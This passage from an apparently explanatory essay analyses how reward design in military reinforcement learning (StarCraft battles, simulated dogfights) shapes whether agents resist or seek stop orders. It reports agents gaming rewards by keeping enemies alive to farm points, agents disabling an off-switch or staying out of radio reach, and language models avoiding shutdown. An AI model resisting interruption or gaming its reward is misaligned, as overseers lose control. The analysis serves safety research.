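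The pattern reverses for an order to hold under fire while the others escape. The unit that holds can only lose points under a separate penalty, but under a shared one it gains if holding saves more units than it puts at risk. An acceptance test that recalls the whole group at once would miss both effects, because no unit stays behind to cover the others or to need cover.

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, compared the two kinds of reward by training ten marines to find and kill three Zealots, strong close-range fighters, in the original StarCraft. When the units could not communicate, those with separate rewards won 74.6 per cent of battles, while those that received the team's average reward won 51.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of telling from an average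 which unit's actions helped. Teams that could communicate won about 88 per cent of the time with either kind of reward. The study measured wins and the length of battles, which do not show whether units with separate rewards refused to sacrifice themselves.

The separate reward in that study also penalized units for surviving a battle without winning it. A unit lost up to 1 point as its health fell, and 0.01 points for every step it spent outside combat. If the battle ended without a win, it lost a further three times its remaining health. A marine that sat out a lost battle unharmed therefore lost more reward than one that died in it. A marine recalled in the middle of such a battle would have been in that position.

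### Retreat, ambush and bait

Units also learn to protect themselves without any survival term. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) trained teams on all 14 SMAC fights with a reward for damage and kills and no penalty for losses. The teams learned to pull badly damaged units out of the fight, hit and run, and sacrifice a unit to deceive the enemy. Retreat makes sense under this reward because a surviving unit can keep dealing damage.

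The clearest sacrifice came in a fight called corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but faster. SMAC's designers expected the six to block a narrow passage so that the enemy could not use its numbers. In the trained team, one or two Zealots instead drew most of the enemy to the other side of the map and died there, while the rest hid in a corner and killed the few Zerglings that came their way. The remaining Zerglings then moved to the far side of the map and waited, and the hidden group killed them one by one from behind. The median win rate over ten training runs was 91 per cent.

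The shared reward made both the baiting and the ambush worthwhile. A commander who recalled the bait too early would have spoiled the ambush and reduced the whole team's reward, including the bait's. The hidden group behaved much as it would under a hold order, but it waited because that led to more kills, and it attacked when doing so increased its reward.

In early SMAC experiments, units learned to run away from the battle, though not to save themselves. When they left the area in which the policies controlled them, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought competently. The researchers, who were training without shaping rewards, had thought the rising scores meant that the teams were learning to fight. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's designers, describes the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection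 of first-hand accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026).

These policies learned to give up control because whatever replaced them won battles. If the replacement had fought badly, the same training would have taught the units to stay inside the boundary. A policy can therefore learn to seek or avoid a handover from what happens after handovers during training, even if the reward has no survival term.

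### Keeping the enemy alive

One SMAC fight shows how the end of a battle can reduce an agent's total reward even when the agent isn't penalized for its own losses. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which would beat them at close quarters. The Stalkers can win by shooting, backing away as the Zealots approach, and shooting again. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same fight as a military scenario called Withdrawing Attack.

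Zealots have shields that absorb damage and slowly grow back. SMAC's default reward gives points for damage to shields as well as to health, so a team can earn points from the same shield repeatedly. In experiments by Zawalski and colleagues, the agents won almost every battle after brief training. Then their average reward rose sharply while their win rate fell, because they had learned to keep the Zealots alive and go on damaging them. Their final median win rate was zero, although three other algorithms reached 98 to 100 per cent on the same fight.

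Dharna and colleagues also include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who saw policies do the same thing in his experiments. The policies let damaged enemies recover when they could have killed them, and then attacked again.

The default settings may have rewarded this more than the designers intended. Gupta and colleagues point out that the software ignores the sign of the change in the enemy's strength, so the agents also earn points if the Zealots regain more shield in a step than they lose. A team could therefore earn points once when a shield grew back and again when it shot the shield down.

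The 200-point bonus for winning did not prevent this because the team loses little by delaying the win. Killing the last Zealot earns 210 points, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zawalski and colleagues used, delaying the kill by one step reduces its value by about 2.1 points. If the team can earn more than that per step from the shields and still expects to win later, it does better by waiting. If it never finishes the fight, it gives up the 210 points, but a long enough stream of shield points can make up for that too.

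An order to abort would have cut off this reward, so a policy trained this far would have scored lower by obeying. Keeping its own Stalkers alive would also have raised its score, since they earned the points. The reward had no survival term, so the problem could not be fixed by deleting one. A designer could instead reward damage only when an enemy's strength falls below its previous lowest level, so that each point of shield counts once.

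The other algorithms kept winning under the same reward. This matters for testing because a reward formula can contain an incentive to prolong a fight that agents learn to exploit under one training method but not another. The agents also looked excellent partway through training, and the problem appeared only with further training, so testers would have learned little about the final version from an early one.

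### TigerClaw and the charge for retreat

Some wargames do not reward survival separately. In *Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames by combining intuitionistic fuzzy numbers with reinforcement learning* (2021), each side has two tanks on a map of hexagons, and the winner is the first to reach a central flag or to destroy both enemy tanks. Tanks can hide in built-up areas, but a side that only hides lets its opponent drive to the flag. If surviving tanks earned points, a side losing the race to the flag could still save part of its score by hiding.

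The US Army Research Laboratory set explicit penalties for both losses and retreat in TigerClaw, a battle it built in StarCraft II. Army experts at Fort Moore in Georgia designed the scenario, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024). It pits Blue, an American-style armoured task force with Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles and aircraft, against Red, a battalion group with artillery and anti-tank missiles. Blue must cross a dry riverbed and destroy the Red force.

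In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), Blue earns 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for each Red unit it destroys. It loses 10 for retreating across the wadi and 10 for each of its own units destroyed. A single network commands all the Blue units, so they always share the penalty for a loss.

They trained four versions of this network for about 112,000 simulated battles each. Two learned in the ordinary way, from the start of the battle. The other two started near the end of a battle that a human had played, then from earlier points as they improved. In each pair, one version received an image of the battlefield, including the terrain, and the other received only a list of numbers. The table gives the average losses and their point values under the reward.

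| Commander | Blue losses | Red losses | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | +142.0 |
| Human example, with image | 2.94 | 13.17 | +102.3 |
| Human example, no image | 10.66 | 13.08 | +24.2 |
| Ordinary training, with image | 13.57 | 15.02 | +14.5 |
| Ordinary training, no image | 11.22 | 12.33 | +11.1 |

All four networks trained with the same loss penalty, yet one lost about three units per battle and another lost more than 13. Three of the four traded units nearly one for one, so the penalty had not made them cautious. Only the network with both the human example and the image kept its losses near the human's. In the human's battle, Blue avoided the Red units near the crossing and fought in a corner of the map.

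Like Greco's distance penalty, the penalty for retreating discourages agents from obeying a recall. Without it, Blue could drive back and forth across the wadi and collect 10 points for each crossing, much as the Stalkers collected points from shields. But the penalty also means Blue loses as many points for withdrawing across the wadi as for a destroyed vehicle.

Waytowich and colleagues do not specify whether the penalty for withdrawing applies once to the whole force or separately to each unit. If it applies once, withdrawing increases the expected reward when it saves more than one unit on average. If it applies to each unit, the penalty is 10 points whether a vehicle withdraws or is destroyed. The loss penalty then gives the network no net incentive to obey a recall, even for a vehicle that is certain to be destroyed if it stays.

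## How a survival term changes the value of being stopped

An alive bonus and a loss penalty both train an agent to avoid destruction. In a simulator where destruction is the only way an episode can end, the two can be made to train exactly the same behavior. Once somebody can stop the aircraft, however, a bonus would train the agent to avoid being stopped, while a penalty can train the same agent to seek it.

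### Two rewards that agree until a stop is possible

Suppose an alive bonus pays b points at the start of every step in which the aircraft still exists, and red destroys the aircraft after N steps. The discounted bonuses add up to:

b + γb + … + γᴺ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

A loss penalty L applied at that moment contributes −γᴺL instead. If L = b/(1 − γ), the two totals differ by b/(1 − γ), however long the aircraft lasts. Because this difference is the same for every possible fight, the two rewards rank all policies identically. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the matching loss penalty is 10 points.

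Now let an operator end the episode early, with no reward or penalty from then on. This might represent a safe landing or a power-down on the ground. Suppose the aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in each step, written h, and leave out kills for the moment. Under the bonus, an aircraft that continues collects b now and will probably face the same situation a step later. If V is the value of continuing, then V = b + γ(1 − h)V. Under the penalty, the aircraft collects nothing now and risks losing L, so V = γ[(1 − h)V − hL]. Solving both gives:

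bonus: V = b / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.1 / 0.0199 = +5.025

penalty: V = −γhL / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = −0.099 / 0.0199 = −4.975

The values still differ by 10, but the stop is worth zero under both rewards, which is less than the value under the bonus and more than the value under the penalty. If the agent can affect whether the stop happens, training on the bonus favours avoiding it and training on the penalty favours causing it. The danger and the discount factor are the same in both cases, and both rewards favour the same choices about staying alive.

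An older result explains the split. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can add a certain kind of shaping reward without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is then:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

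Any addition to the reward other than potential-based shaping may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. If every state in which the aircraft exists has a potential of b/(1 − γ) and the destroyed state has a potential of zero, the shaping term F is −b in an ordinary step, which cancels the alive bonus. In the step that destroys the aircraft, the bonus and F sum to −γb/(1 − γ), which is the loss penalty discounted by one step. The loss penalty is therefore the alive bonus plus shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

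A survival term stops being harmless when an episode can end in more than one way. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the total shaping reward over an episode depends on the potential of the final state, so the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. In the paper's example, one ending gives 100 points and another gives none, but potentials of 10 and 1,000 respectively make the second ending score higher when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.1. A penalty that applies to losses but not to stops has the same effect, because it treats a stopped aircraft as if it still had the 10 points of potential that it had in flight.

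A designer can make the two rewards agree again by adding 10 points for a stop under the bonus, or by subtracting 10 points for a stop under the penalty. Either change makes one agent value a stop as the other already does. Time limits cause a smaller mismatch, because an aircraft that survives to the limit also ends its episode without being destroyed. With these numbers and a limit of 300 steps, the mismatch is about half a point.

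### Adding the kills

A combat agent also has something to gain from continuing. Let k be the chance of a kill in each step, K the points for a kill, and suppose the fight goes on after each one. Continuing is then worth more than a stop whenever

b + γ(kK − hL) > 0

The left-hand side is the average reward from one more step of fighting. Dividing it by 1 − γ(1 − h) gives the full value of continuing. If a kill ends the fight, the divisor changes but the sign does not, so the condition still holds.

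The table uses a 2 per cent chance of a kill worth 5 points and a 1 per cent chance of a loss.

| Loss penalty | Value of continuing, no alive bonus | Value of continuing, alive bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.97 | +10.00 |
| 5 | +2.49 | +7.51 |
| 10 | 0 | +5.03 |
| 20 | −4.97 | +0.05 |
| 30 | −9.95 | −4.92 |

The top left figure is for Hamilton's imaginary drone, which had no survival term. Being stopped would reduce its score by nearly 5 points. Adding a loss penalty makes that reduction smaller, and a penalty of 10 points eliminates it. Adding an alive bonus makes it larger. So even in this simple model, whether a survival term makes an agent resist being stopped depends on the kind of term.

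A penalty for each step is a negative alive bonus, and it makes any ending more attractive. Greco's penalty of 0.08 points per step matters little next to the 250 points added for a kill and the 250 deducted for a loss. At γ = 0.99, and ignoring the other terms, an agent would offset the penalty if it could expect one more kill than losses about every 3,000 steps.

The chances k and h also change during a fight. For the agent with a loss penalty of 10 and no alive bonus, continuing and stopping were worth the same. If it moves into position behind its opponent and its risk of loss falls to 0.5 per cent per step, continuing becomes worth about 3.3 points. If it comes under fire and the risk rises to 4 per cent, continuing is worth about −6. The same agent may therefore gain reward by avoiding a stop when it is winning and by accepting one when it is losing. Tests that recall only aircraft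 in trouble would miss the cases where the agent has a reason to avoid stopping.

The model assumes that the aircraft faces the same odds until something ends the fight, and that a stop carries no danger of its own. An aircraft with a loss penalty might also be able to fly somewhere safe, neither fighting nor stopping. If it could loiter there at no risk, continuing would be worth zero, and the reward would favor neither continuing nor stopping.

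### Survival bias

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change how an agent behaves, but it can when the agent receives zero after an episode ends. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analysed an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected return. They defined death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, and proved that such an agent behaves as if death were a state that gives zero reward forever.

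Two further theorems show that an agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if they are always negative. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to reverse the behaviour. The Swiss escape policy is close to the second case because its reward consisted only of deductions, so no flight could score better than a stop, which scored zero.

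Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in trained agents. They studied imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations rather than from a designer's reward. A second network scores how closely each action resembles the expert's, and the training software converts that score into a reward. In one common conversion, the reward is never negative and the end of the episode counts as zero.

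Their smallest example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that steps back once earns almost nothing for that step but collects the reward for the first step twice. With γ at 0.99, the detour earns about 1.06 points and the expert's route about 0.77, so training would favour the detour.

Kostrikov and colleagues then replaced the second network with an untrained one that gave every action the same positive reward, which amounts to a pure alive bonus. The agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ended when it fell over. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one that copied the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the reward that was never negative failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

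Another common method, whose rewards tend to be negative, caused the opposite problem. Early in training, agents often ended their episodes as soon as they could, because each extra step lowered their score. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias and termination bias, and they correspond to the two signs in the calculation above. The experiments show how strongly training responds to the value of ending an episode, but none of these agents received an order to stop, so the results don't show how an agent would treat one.

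As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed giving the ended state its own reward, r per step, and letting the training software learn its size. An ending is then worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r when γ is 0.99. In the bonus example, a reward of about 0.051 points per step after a stop would make up for the 5.025 points that the aircraft gives up. But the reward needed depends on the chance of loss. If that falls to 0.1 per cent per step, continuing is worth about 9.1 points and the same reward is too small.

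The 2020 paper adds that a single learned value for "ended" cannot distinguish between different endings, a problem that matters more in combat. A fight can end with a kill, a loss, a time-out or a landing after a recall. If these all share one value, an agent that learns to avoid being shot down may also learn to avoid landing.

### Survival learned from recordings

An agent can also learn to prolong its episodes when the reward gives it no reason to. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying actions themselves. Algorithms for this kind of training are usually pessimistic: they assume the worst about situations the recordings do not cover.

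Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: all zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On the one-legged robot, agents trained on wrong rewards often performed much better than the policies that had produced the recordings. They stayed upright longer, and in some cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

A small grid with a key and some lava shows how this can happen. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava stopped at once, while recordings in which it reached the key could continue indefinitely. The pessimistic algorithm gave short recordings the lowest value because it treated whatever would have followed as the worst case. It learned to avoid the lava and reach the key under all three wrong rewards. The effect disappeared on a two-legged running task whose recordings were all 1,000 steps long.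 There, agents trained on wrong rewards did at best about as well as agents trained to copy the data.

Li and colleagues use "survival instinct" to mean a tendency to remain in situations that the recordings cover. This tendency protects the aircraft only if the recordings make safe flying look like the way to remain in those situations. Suppose a developer trained a combat agent on recorded exercises, and each recording stopped when a controller called the aircraft home. The recalled flights would be shorter than the others, so a pessimistic algorithm could learn to avoid recalls as it learned to avoid lava. If the recordings continued through the landing, and the software treated the landed aircraft as permanently parked and safe, the same tendency would favour going home.

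This is a conjecture about combat agents, and most of those described so far learned by trial and error in a simulator. But developers who do use recordings can easily check for it. Li and colleagues recommend retraining with wrong rewards to find out how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the data. If an agent trained with every reward set to zero still avoided recalls, deleting the survival term from the reward would not solve the problem.

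### Whether almost any goal favours staying on

In the condition for continuing, kills alone can be enough for the agent to lose reward by being stopped. This is one case of a general argument about goals and survival. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system pursuing a goal efficiently would act to avoid being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives his reason as the fact that being destroyed or disabled stops a system from making progress towards nearly any objective. Nobody has to program the tendency in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included survival among a few "instrumental" goals that would help with a wide range of final ones, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

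On this view, a system protects whatever its task needs, whether or not that includes itself. In *SurvAIval* (2026), language-model agents resisted cost cuts that would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent) at least as often as cuts that would remove the agent (51 per cent).

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into theorems about what the best policies for different reward functions have in common. Suppose an agent can settle in any one of ten states, running in nine and off in one, and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If each state has a different reward, being off is the best choice only when the "off" state has the highest one, which is true in one tenth of the possible arrangements of those rewards.

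The proof extends this idea of swapping rewards between states. For every reward function that favours the single state, at least one rearrangement of its rewards favours the larger set. The paper applies this result to Pac-Man, where being caught leads to one "game over" state and surviving leads to thousands of others. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate capture, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

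"Most" here means most rearrangements, counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions at random, but add that it may be hard to write one without bad incentives of this kind. A combat reward that heavily penalizes loss of the platform and gives zero for being stopped is a deliberate choice from the minority. As the calculation above shows, such a reward can make stopping the better option, which is consistent with the theorem.

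The theorem also covers only optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states, and its result about shutdown requires an agent that values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in a 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, he has argued that trained policies do not in general optimise their reward. A policy acquires the habits that training reinforced, which may fall well short of the best policy the reward allows.

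The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that showing survival helps with one of an agent's goals does not show that it helps with all of them taken together. Respect for human preferences, for instance, could count against staying on. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it.

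For a combat agent, the "set of goals" in this objection is a sum of terms with weights that a designer chose. Suppose the agent with the alive bonus also earns 3 points for obeying a recall. Continuing is worth 5.025, so the agent still scores higher by continuing. If obeying earned 6 points, the agent would score higher by obeying. Thorstad is right that the bonus alone doesn't determine which will happen, but the developer can find out by adding up the terms. At 6 points, however, the agent would also gain by provoking a recall, perhaps by flying in a way that alarms its operator.

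A theorem by Elliott Thornley covers both dangers. As Thorstad sets it out, it concerns an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, press the button itself, or leave it alone. Under six conditions, most of them familiar assumptions about consistent preferences, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when it stays on, and will reliably press it if it prefers what follows when it is off. These are the two agents in the first calculation, with +5.025 and −4.975.

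Thorstad replies that an order can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. An agent might similarly take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would turn out badly, or care about respecting the request itself. This reply is good for agents that have learned to value human wishes, but weaker for an agent trained on the rewards in this section, because the reward for continuing is the same whether or not anyone has given an order.

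Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits what the agent saw in training, so training doesn't constrain the rewards for states the agent never visited. If shutdown leads to one such state and the alternatives lead to many, most of the fitting reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad answers that modern systems generalise, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

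His evidence comes largely from language models, which learn from a lot of text about theft, snakes and orders. PHANG-MAN learned from simulated gunfights that included no orders, so it had much less to generalise from. That makes the reply weaker for combat agents, but it doesn't support the assumption of equal likelihood either. A policy recalled for the first time might carry on fighting, or do something nobody intended.

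Thorstad mainly challenges the claim that AI systems could resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe for humanity, and he expects critics to accept that some systems resist in some situations. A buyer of combat aircraft is worried about a much smaller failure, so much of Thorstad's case for demanding stronger evidence does not apply.

### Survival as an end in itself

In the instrumental argument, survival is a means, and an agent should give it up when it no longer serves the goal. A survival term rewards survival as though it were an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do. The US Army Research Office supported the work.

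The example has three states. The agent starts in the first, which gives no reward, and at each step has a small chance of moving to the second. The second state subtracts 1 point, and there the agent can either stay or move to the third, which gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the start. If the chance of leaving the first state is 1 per cent and the large reward is 100 points, the best policy always moves on to the third state and averages about 0.97 points per step.

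Suppose the designer gives the second state a reward of 5 because it leads to the prize. Going for the prize now earns about 1.03 points per step, while staying in the second state earns 5. The agent therefore never leaves that state, and by the original measure it loses a point at every step, the worst possible result. According to Marklund and colleagues, such failures are likely when the real goal is hard to reach often and the step towards it is easy to repeat.

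An alive bonus fits this description, because kills are rare and the bonus for another second in the air is easy to collect. A loss penalty fits it less well, because an aircraft can't accumulate points by surviving. An air force that wants its aircraft to survive to fight again would therefore have a reason to prefer the penalty, apart from its effect on stop orders.

Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on rewards that software learns from human choices. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to favour the one that suggests a better outcome later, but common methods record that preference as a reward for what the clip shows. If officers judged clips of air combat, they might well prefer those that end with the aircraft intact, because an intact aircraft can still win. The software could then learn a survival term that nobody wrote, and a buyer who inspected only the hand-written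 part of the reward would not find it.

Rewarding the stop can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for each step towards shutdown may stay on to keep collecting those rewards. For a recall, the equivalent would be points for every second spent flying near the base, which an aircraft could earn indefinitely by circling the runway. The shaping rule of Ng and colleagues avoids this by deducting the points earned on approach if the aircraft flies away again. But with the potential at zero after touchdown, as Grześ requires, the rule also adds no net incentive to land, so the landing itself needs a reward large enough to outweigh the reward for continuing to fight.

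## How stop orders are represented in training

A reward for landing can shape a policy only if landings, and the orders that lead to them, occur in training. A simulator can leave orders out, let an order end the episode, let an operator take over the controls, or give the order to the policy as an input. The same survival reward can affect obedience quite differently depending on which of these the developer chose.

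### Orders that never appear

PHANG-MAN and Greco's agents have no input that could carry an order, so after a recall the policy keeps fighting until other software or a pilot takes over. The survival term in its reward affects only how it fights until then.

A developer might reserve an input for a stop order and leave it at zero throughout training, in case a customer asks for it later. Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the connections from an input that is always zero normally keep their random starting values. In a network like PHANG-MAN's flying policies, the first real recall would send a signal through 12,288 of these untrained connections at once. The aircraft might turn in any direction or not respond at all.

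Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, present a theorem predicting that agents in unfamiliar situations will mostly avoid shutdown, though Thorstad disputes it. A small experiment suggests less consistent behavior. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two agents to cross a bridge over lava on a map of a few dozen squares, then moved the bridge by one square. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. A combat policy that receives its first stop order in service may be just as erratic.

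### Ending an episode and cutting it off

Programmers can represent a stop order by ending the episode. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface between agents and simulators, distinguishes two ways to end one: termination, after which no further rewards exist, and truncation, where the simulator stops an episode that could have continued.

The difference lies in one line of the learning algorithm. After each step, many algorithms adjust their estimate of the return towards a target:

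if the order terminates the episode: target = r

if the order truncates it: target = r + γV(next state)

Here V is the agent's estimate of what continuing would have been worth. For the aircraft with an alive bonus of 0.1, continuing was worth 5.025 points. Its target is 0.1 when a stop terminates the episode and 5.07 when a stop truncates it. An ordinary step that the aircraft survives also has a target of 5.07. For the aircraft with a loss penalty of 10, the target is 0 for termination and −4.93 for either truncation or an ordinary step that it survives. Truncation therefore removes the first aircraft's incentive to avoid a stop and the second's incentive to seek one.

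A test that looks only for resistance to shutdown would miss agents that seek it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) classes Martin and colleagues' agent with only negative rewards as not resisting shutdown, even though the agent seeks shutdown.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend estimating future value whenever an episode ends for a reason outside the task, which would include an operator's stop. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Another version of the robot could see the time remaining, and its task ended at the limit. It learned to throw itself forward and fall in the last moments, because the fall gained distance and brought no later penalty.

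An agent flying a combat aircraft could learn the same habit if a recall ended the episode and the agent knew when it was due. A last-second attack could still earn points for a hit, while red's return fire would arrive after scoring had stopped. A larger penalty for losing the aircraft would not discourage this, because the episode would end before the penalty applied.

Truncation avoids that problem but gives the policy no practice in flying home, so it suits a power-down on the ground or a handover to an autopilot better than a recall that the policy must carry out itself. A buyer may also struggle to find out which method a developer used. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the way researchers handle time limits affects the final policy, and that they often don't document it.

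### Taking over the controls

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the job its owner wants done. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Working outside then earns about 0.5 points per attempt, so the interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors, even though its reward includes no term for survival.

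Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an agent for the reward it lost with each interruption. The 2016 paper instead treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy, such as turning for home, chooses the actions while the episode continues. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

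Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Both learn a value Q for each action in each situation, which estimates the return from taking that action. They use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

Suppose blue can approach red directly, along a route where its commander breaks off half of all attacks, or behind a ridge that blocks the commander's radio. An attack earns 10 points on the direct route and 7 on the ridge route, and turning away earns nothing. Q-learning values the direct route at 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points, however often the commander intervenes. Sarsa values it at 4.95 because it averages the attacks with the turns the commander imposes. Both value the ridge route at 6.93, so Q-learning learns to approach directly, while Sarsa learns to fly behind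 the ridge, where orders cannot reach it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their modified version of Sarsa, Safe-Sarsa, calculates the target from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

The proofs' conditions are awkward for a weapon. To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button, with a probability that falls towards zero. In one schedule, a press takes effect with probability 1 − c/ln t after t steps. If c is 1, that probability is about 93 per cent after a million steps and 95 per cent after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration, and whatever the value of c, this kind of training belongs in a simulator. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume a finite number of situations, all reachable from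 one another. In a simulated dogfight, however, speeds and positions are continuous, and a destroyed aircraft stays destroyed until the next episode.

Safe interruptibility means only that training has not taught the policy to avoid or provoke the override. It doesn't make the policy obey, so the override still has to force the stop. An agent that acts as though it will never be recalled also has no reason to save fuel for the flight home. Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of interruptions announced in advance, for which an agent should prepare.

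Whether an algorithm adapts to overrides depends on whether the imposed actions enter its learning targets. Researchers at first attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour that produced its experience, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not predict which algorithms adapt, because a version of Sarsa can ignore overrides and remain on-policy. Methods that keep whichever complete policy scores best, such as evolution strategies, adapt the most. They can favour policies that stay away from places where overrides happen, and also policies that avoid triggering one. Langlois and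 Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Ignoring overrides is a disadvantage in combat. Langlois and Everitt warn that agents that do this will not learn to avoid damage to themselves that changes which actions they can carry out. If a simulator represented a jammed rudder as an override, a Q-learning agent would value flying into gunfire as though its rudder would still work afterwards. A developer who trained this way would have more reason to add a separate penalty for being hit.

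### The off-switch experiment

Leike and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested the theory on neural networks in 2017. A simulated robot earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step, in episodes of at most 100 steps. The short route passed through a square where, half the time, an interruption held the robot in place until the episode ended. The robot could disable the interruption by taking a slightly longer route and stepping on a button. It lost a few points by taking the detour, but if it was interrupted, it missed the 50 points for the goal and lost a point for every remaining step.

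The researchers trained A2C, an on-policy algorithm, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, as the theory predicted, ignored the interruptions.

The reward had no survival term, and the interruption did not harm the robot. The A2C agent disabled its off-switch because being stopped kept it from the goal, which is the same incentive as in Hamilton's drone story. The experiment shows that this kind of resistance can arise without a survival term, but it does not show what adding one would do.

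Rainbow's good behaviour also depended on two settings. When an interruption replaced the robot's chosen action, the software had to record the action the robot actually took, which required a change to the code. Leike and colleagues also limited Rainbow to one-step targets, although the algorithm normally uses targets that span several steps, to avoid the "partial on-policy behavior" they had seen in another test. In that test, the robot could drink whisky that made most of its later moves random, and an agent with three-step targets quickly learned to avoid it. That behaviour was desirable there, but the same sensitivity to imposed actions would have taught the agent to avoid interruptions.

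The experiment is nine years old and used a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Langlois and Everitt's experiments in 2021 agreed with their theory, and a group led by Carissa Cullen used gridworlds again in 2026 to test a remedy. Other researchers have tested language models, some of which have avoided a shutdown to finish a task.

### Half a second of someone else's flying

Combat agents are often trained with the multi-step targets that Leike and colleagues switched off. A multi-step target adds up the rewards from n recorded steps before it uses an estimate, and if an operator was flying during some of those steps, the operator's choices enter the sum. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the shortfall in the target when the recorded actions differ from the policy's own:

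shortfall = Σ γⁱ [Q(sᵢ, policy's own action) − Q(sᵢ, recorded action)], for i from 1 to n − 1

The shortfall is zero when n is 1, because the sum is empty. For larger n it is usually positive, because the policy normally picks the action with the highest estimated value.

PHANG-MAN learned with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that computes its learning targets using the next action from the current policy, much as Safe-Sarsa does. With one-step targets, overrides should therefore not bias what it learns. But Pope and colleagues used targets of up to 25 steps for the flying policies and up to 5 for the selector, about half a second of flight in each case. They mention no correction for differences between the recorded actions and the current policy's in their description of the training framework.

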